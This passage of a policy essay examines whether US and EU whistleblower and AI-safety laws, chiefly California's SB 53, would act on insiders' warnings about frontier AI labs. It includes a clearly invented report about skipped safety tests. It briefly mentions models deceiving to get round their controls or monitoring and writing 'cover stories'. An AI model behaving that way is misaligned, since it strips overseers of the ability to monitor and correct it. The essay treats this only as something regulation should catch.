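| New York's whistleblower law | Employees | A substantial and specific danger, or a violation of law | In force; the RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027 |
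| SEC rules | People who report to the SEC in writing | A possible violation of securities law | In force |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and contractors | A violation of federal law, a security lapse or a poor response to a danger | Pending |
| EU law and code of practice | People with work-related information; enforceable for staff under EU contracts | Systemic risks, on reasonable grounds | Enforcement due from August 2026 |

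### How Coxon's claims would fare

If a covered employee in California had sent the main claims of Coxon's thread to the Attorney General instead of posting them, most of the claims would have had very little effect under SB 53.

| Claim | Protected from retaliation? | Enough to open an inquiry? | Enough for a penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither company "is acting responsibly" | Doubtful without a named danger or breach | No | No |
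| AI systems will soon be able to "hack anything" | Possibly, if linked to a model and a missing safeguard | At most a reason to request the company's risk assessments | No, because a dangerous capability is not itself a violation |
| The people building AI believe it could kill everyone | Doubtful on its own | No | No |
| Many executives sound calmer in the press than in private | Yes, if the employee can identify a statement that seems false or misleading | Yes, with a name, a statement and a date | Only if the statement was materially false or misleading |
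| Entering the race is a "hubristic gamble" | No | No | No |
| American labs could agree to slow down | No | No | No |

The claim about executives is surprisingly promising, because SB 53 forbids a developer to make a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models", unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If an executive wrote to colleagues that the company's newest model could escape its controls, then announced later that day that it could not, the Attorney General would have good reason to investigate. But an executive who privately puts the risk of extinction at 10% and talks calmly in public about curing diseases has not said anything false.

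Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence would not support a penalty either. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it manages catastrophic risks, including those from using its models internally, but does not require it to solve alignment. An official could reasonably check whether Anthropic acknowledges this gap in its framework as candidly as Hubinger did.

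Coxon's suggestion that labs slow down together has already led to a lawsuit against the companies that took it up. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that four subscribers to AI services accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of breaking antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown.

The roundup also mentions an allegation much closer to what an investigator needs. The New York Times reported on 29 September that OpenAI employees had warned that the company oversaw its model testing poorly, but executives dismissed the warnings to keep releases on schedule. Coxon never gave this kind of detail about OpenAI. An official would still have to find out which releases the allegation concerned and whether OpenAI had promised anything stricter.

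### An invented example

The following company, model and events are all invented. A pretraining researcher at Larkfield AI, a large developer in California, believes that "they cut corners under pressure". In that form the complaint is no more useful to an official than Coxon's first post. The researcher could turn it into this report:

| Part of the report | Content |
|---|---|
| Commitment broken | Section 4.2 of Larkfield's published framework, dated 1 June 2026. Staff must finish all 18 tests for autonomous hacking before more than 100 employees use a new model. |
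| Date | 13 October 2026 |
| Model | Larkfield-5, not yet released |
| Observation | At 9 a.m. the test tracker listed 11 of the 18 tests as finished. At 10 a.m. about 900 engineers received access. In the launch channel, the head of testing had written that the other seven tests needed six more days. A vice president had replied that a rival had launched its model the day before. |
| Inference | Larkfield opened the model early because of the rival's launch, without finishing the seven tests. |
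| Unknown | Whether someone recorded the tests elsewhere, approved an exception or changed section 4.2 |
| Records | The tracker's edit history, the model's access log and the launch channel's messages for 12 and 13 October |
| Witnesses | The head of testing, the vice president and the two engineers running the tests |
| What an inspector should request | The original records, every version of the framework since June with its date of approval, any written exception, and the company's next summary to the state of risks from internal use |

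Separating observation from inference protects the researcher as well as the company. If the seven tests turn out to be in another database, the researcher has still described the tracker accurately and had reasonable cause to suspect a breach. The separation also shows that the legal case doesn't depend on the phrase "under pressure", though that part of the complaint would most interest a journalist. If the tests were unfinished, Larkfield broke section 4.2 whether it was racing a rival or had lost track of them.

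The report lists where an official can find the documents instead of including leaked copies. This avoids much of the trouble with confidentiality agreements and leaves obtaining the documents to someone with the power to demand them. Kodama and Chen advise consulting a lawyer before any disclosure, including an internal one.

California's general labour law would protect the researcher as an employee reporting a suspected violation, even though they don't work on safety. The report would also justify an inquiry, since checking the access log and the tracker would settle most of it. The threshold formula implies that an inquiry requiring so little work is worth opening even if the official thinks the report is more likely wrong than right.

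A penalty would be harder to get, because only the Attorney General can seek one, in a civil action, and would have to prove the breach in court. Larkfield might reply that it had already changed section 4.2 but not yet published the change, since SB 53 gives a company 30 days to publish a change to its framework along with a justification. The inspector should therefore ask when the company approved each version. Even if the state won, the fine could not exceed $1 million per violation, whereas Anthropic raised about $79 billion when it sold its shares.

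The concern in this example is actionable only because Larkfield made such a precise promise. If section 4.2 had said that the company "aims to conduct appropriate testing", the same events might not have violated it. SB 53 therefore gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, and an insider's report cannot be more precise than the rule it relies on. The RAISE Act should help, because it will require more detailed frameworks.

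Companies can also drop a precise promise that becomes inconvenient. In February, a month after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to halt development. Even if the pledge had been part of its legally binding framework, the law would have allowed the change as long as the company published and justified it.

### What no report can supply

A report can direct an official to a record, but it cannot create a duty to keep or disclose that record, or a power to inspect it. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no broad American requirement for developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Disclosure duties mostly depend on some other consequence:

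- A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors.
- State laws require companies to notify people whose personal data a breach has exposed.
- The Federal Trade Commission can act if a company deceives consumers, for example by making inaccurate claims about its safeguards.

A company that discovers alarming behaviour in a test may therefore have no clear duty to tell the public. The commission's power over deception has the same weakness as SB 53, because Anthropic's claim to have "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" is much harder to prove false than a statement that staff completed 18 tests.

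Many disclosure rules apply only after an incident, but insiders often warn about something that has not happened. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an online monitor whose entry *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* classifies Coxon's resignation as an AI "hazard" rather than an "incident", because it involved a plausible future harm and no actual one. An AI system generated the label, which does not represent the OECD's official view and has no legal effect. The label is still sensible, and for the same reason an incident-reporting law would not have required anyone to report what worried Coxon.

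Under an important exception in SB 53, a developer must tell California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering that a model has used deception to get round its controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This applies even if nobody was harmed, but only if the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it. The "cover stories" that lab employees described to Axios in November might qualify under this exception if the models wrote them during ordinary work, but not if they appeared only in such tests.

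Outsiders may never find out which it was, because these reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office will publish only anonymous, combined information in annual reports due from January 2027. Members of the public can also report incidents. They have to give the date, a short description and the reasons the event qualifies, but the office is only required to review reports from developers.

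SB 53 also doesn't give any agency the right to enter a lab or test a model. California's Attorney General can demand documents while investigating a suspected violation, but needs a reason to suspect one first. The EU's AI Office is better placed because it can request information from developers and seek access to their models for its own evaluations. California took a smaller step in September by passing two laws that, according to Lau and colleagues, set up systems to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors. Certification is of little use, though, if companies can refuse to give evaluators access.

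*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study whose lead writer was Scott Singer, gives a more favourable account of SB 53. On this view, the law relies on companies to design their own safety practices because they have most of the expertise, and it requires them to disclose evidence that governments can use to check their claims and write better rules later. The study still concludes that California must strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. One author has since joined Anthropic and another the Office of Emergency Services, so the project had links to both the industry and the state.

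The hardest case for current law is the one Coxon cared about most, a company that starts training a superintelligent system it does not understand. SB 53 requires companies to review their risk assessments when they decide to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, but not before they train it. A covered employee who learned of such a training run the day before it began could send the Attorney General a report identifying the date, the model, the records and the witnesses, and would probably be safe from retaliation. But unless the company had promised in its framework not to start, the run would not violate SB 53, and the law would give the Attorney General no power to delay it.
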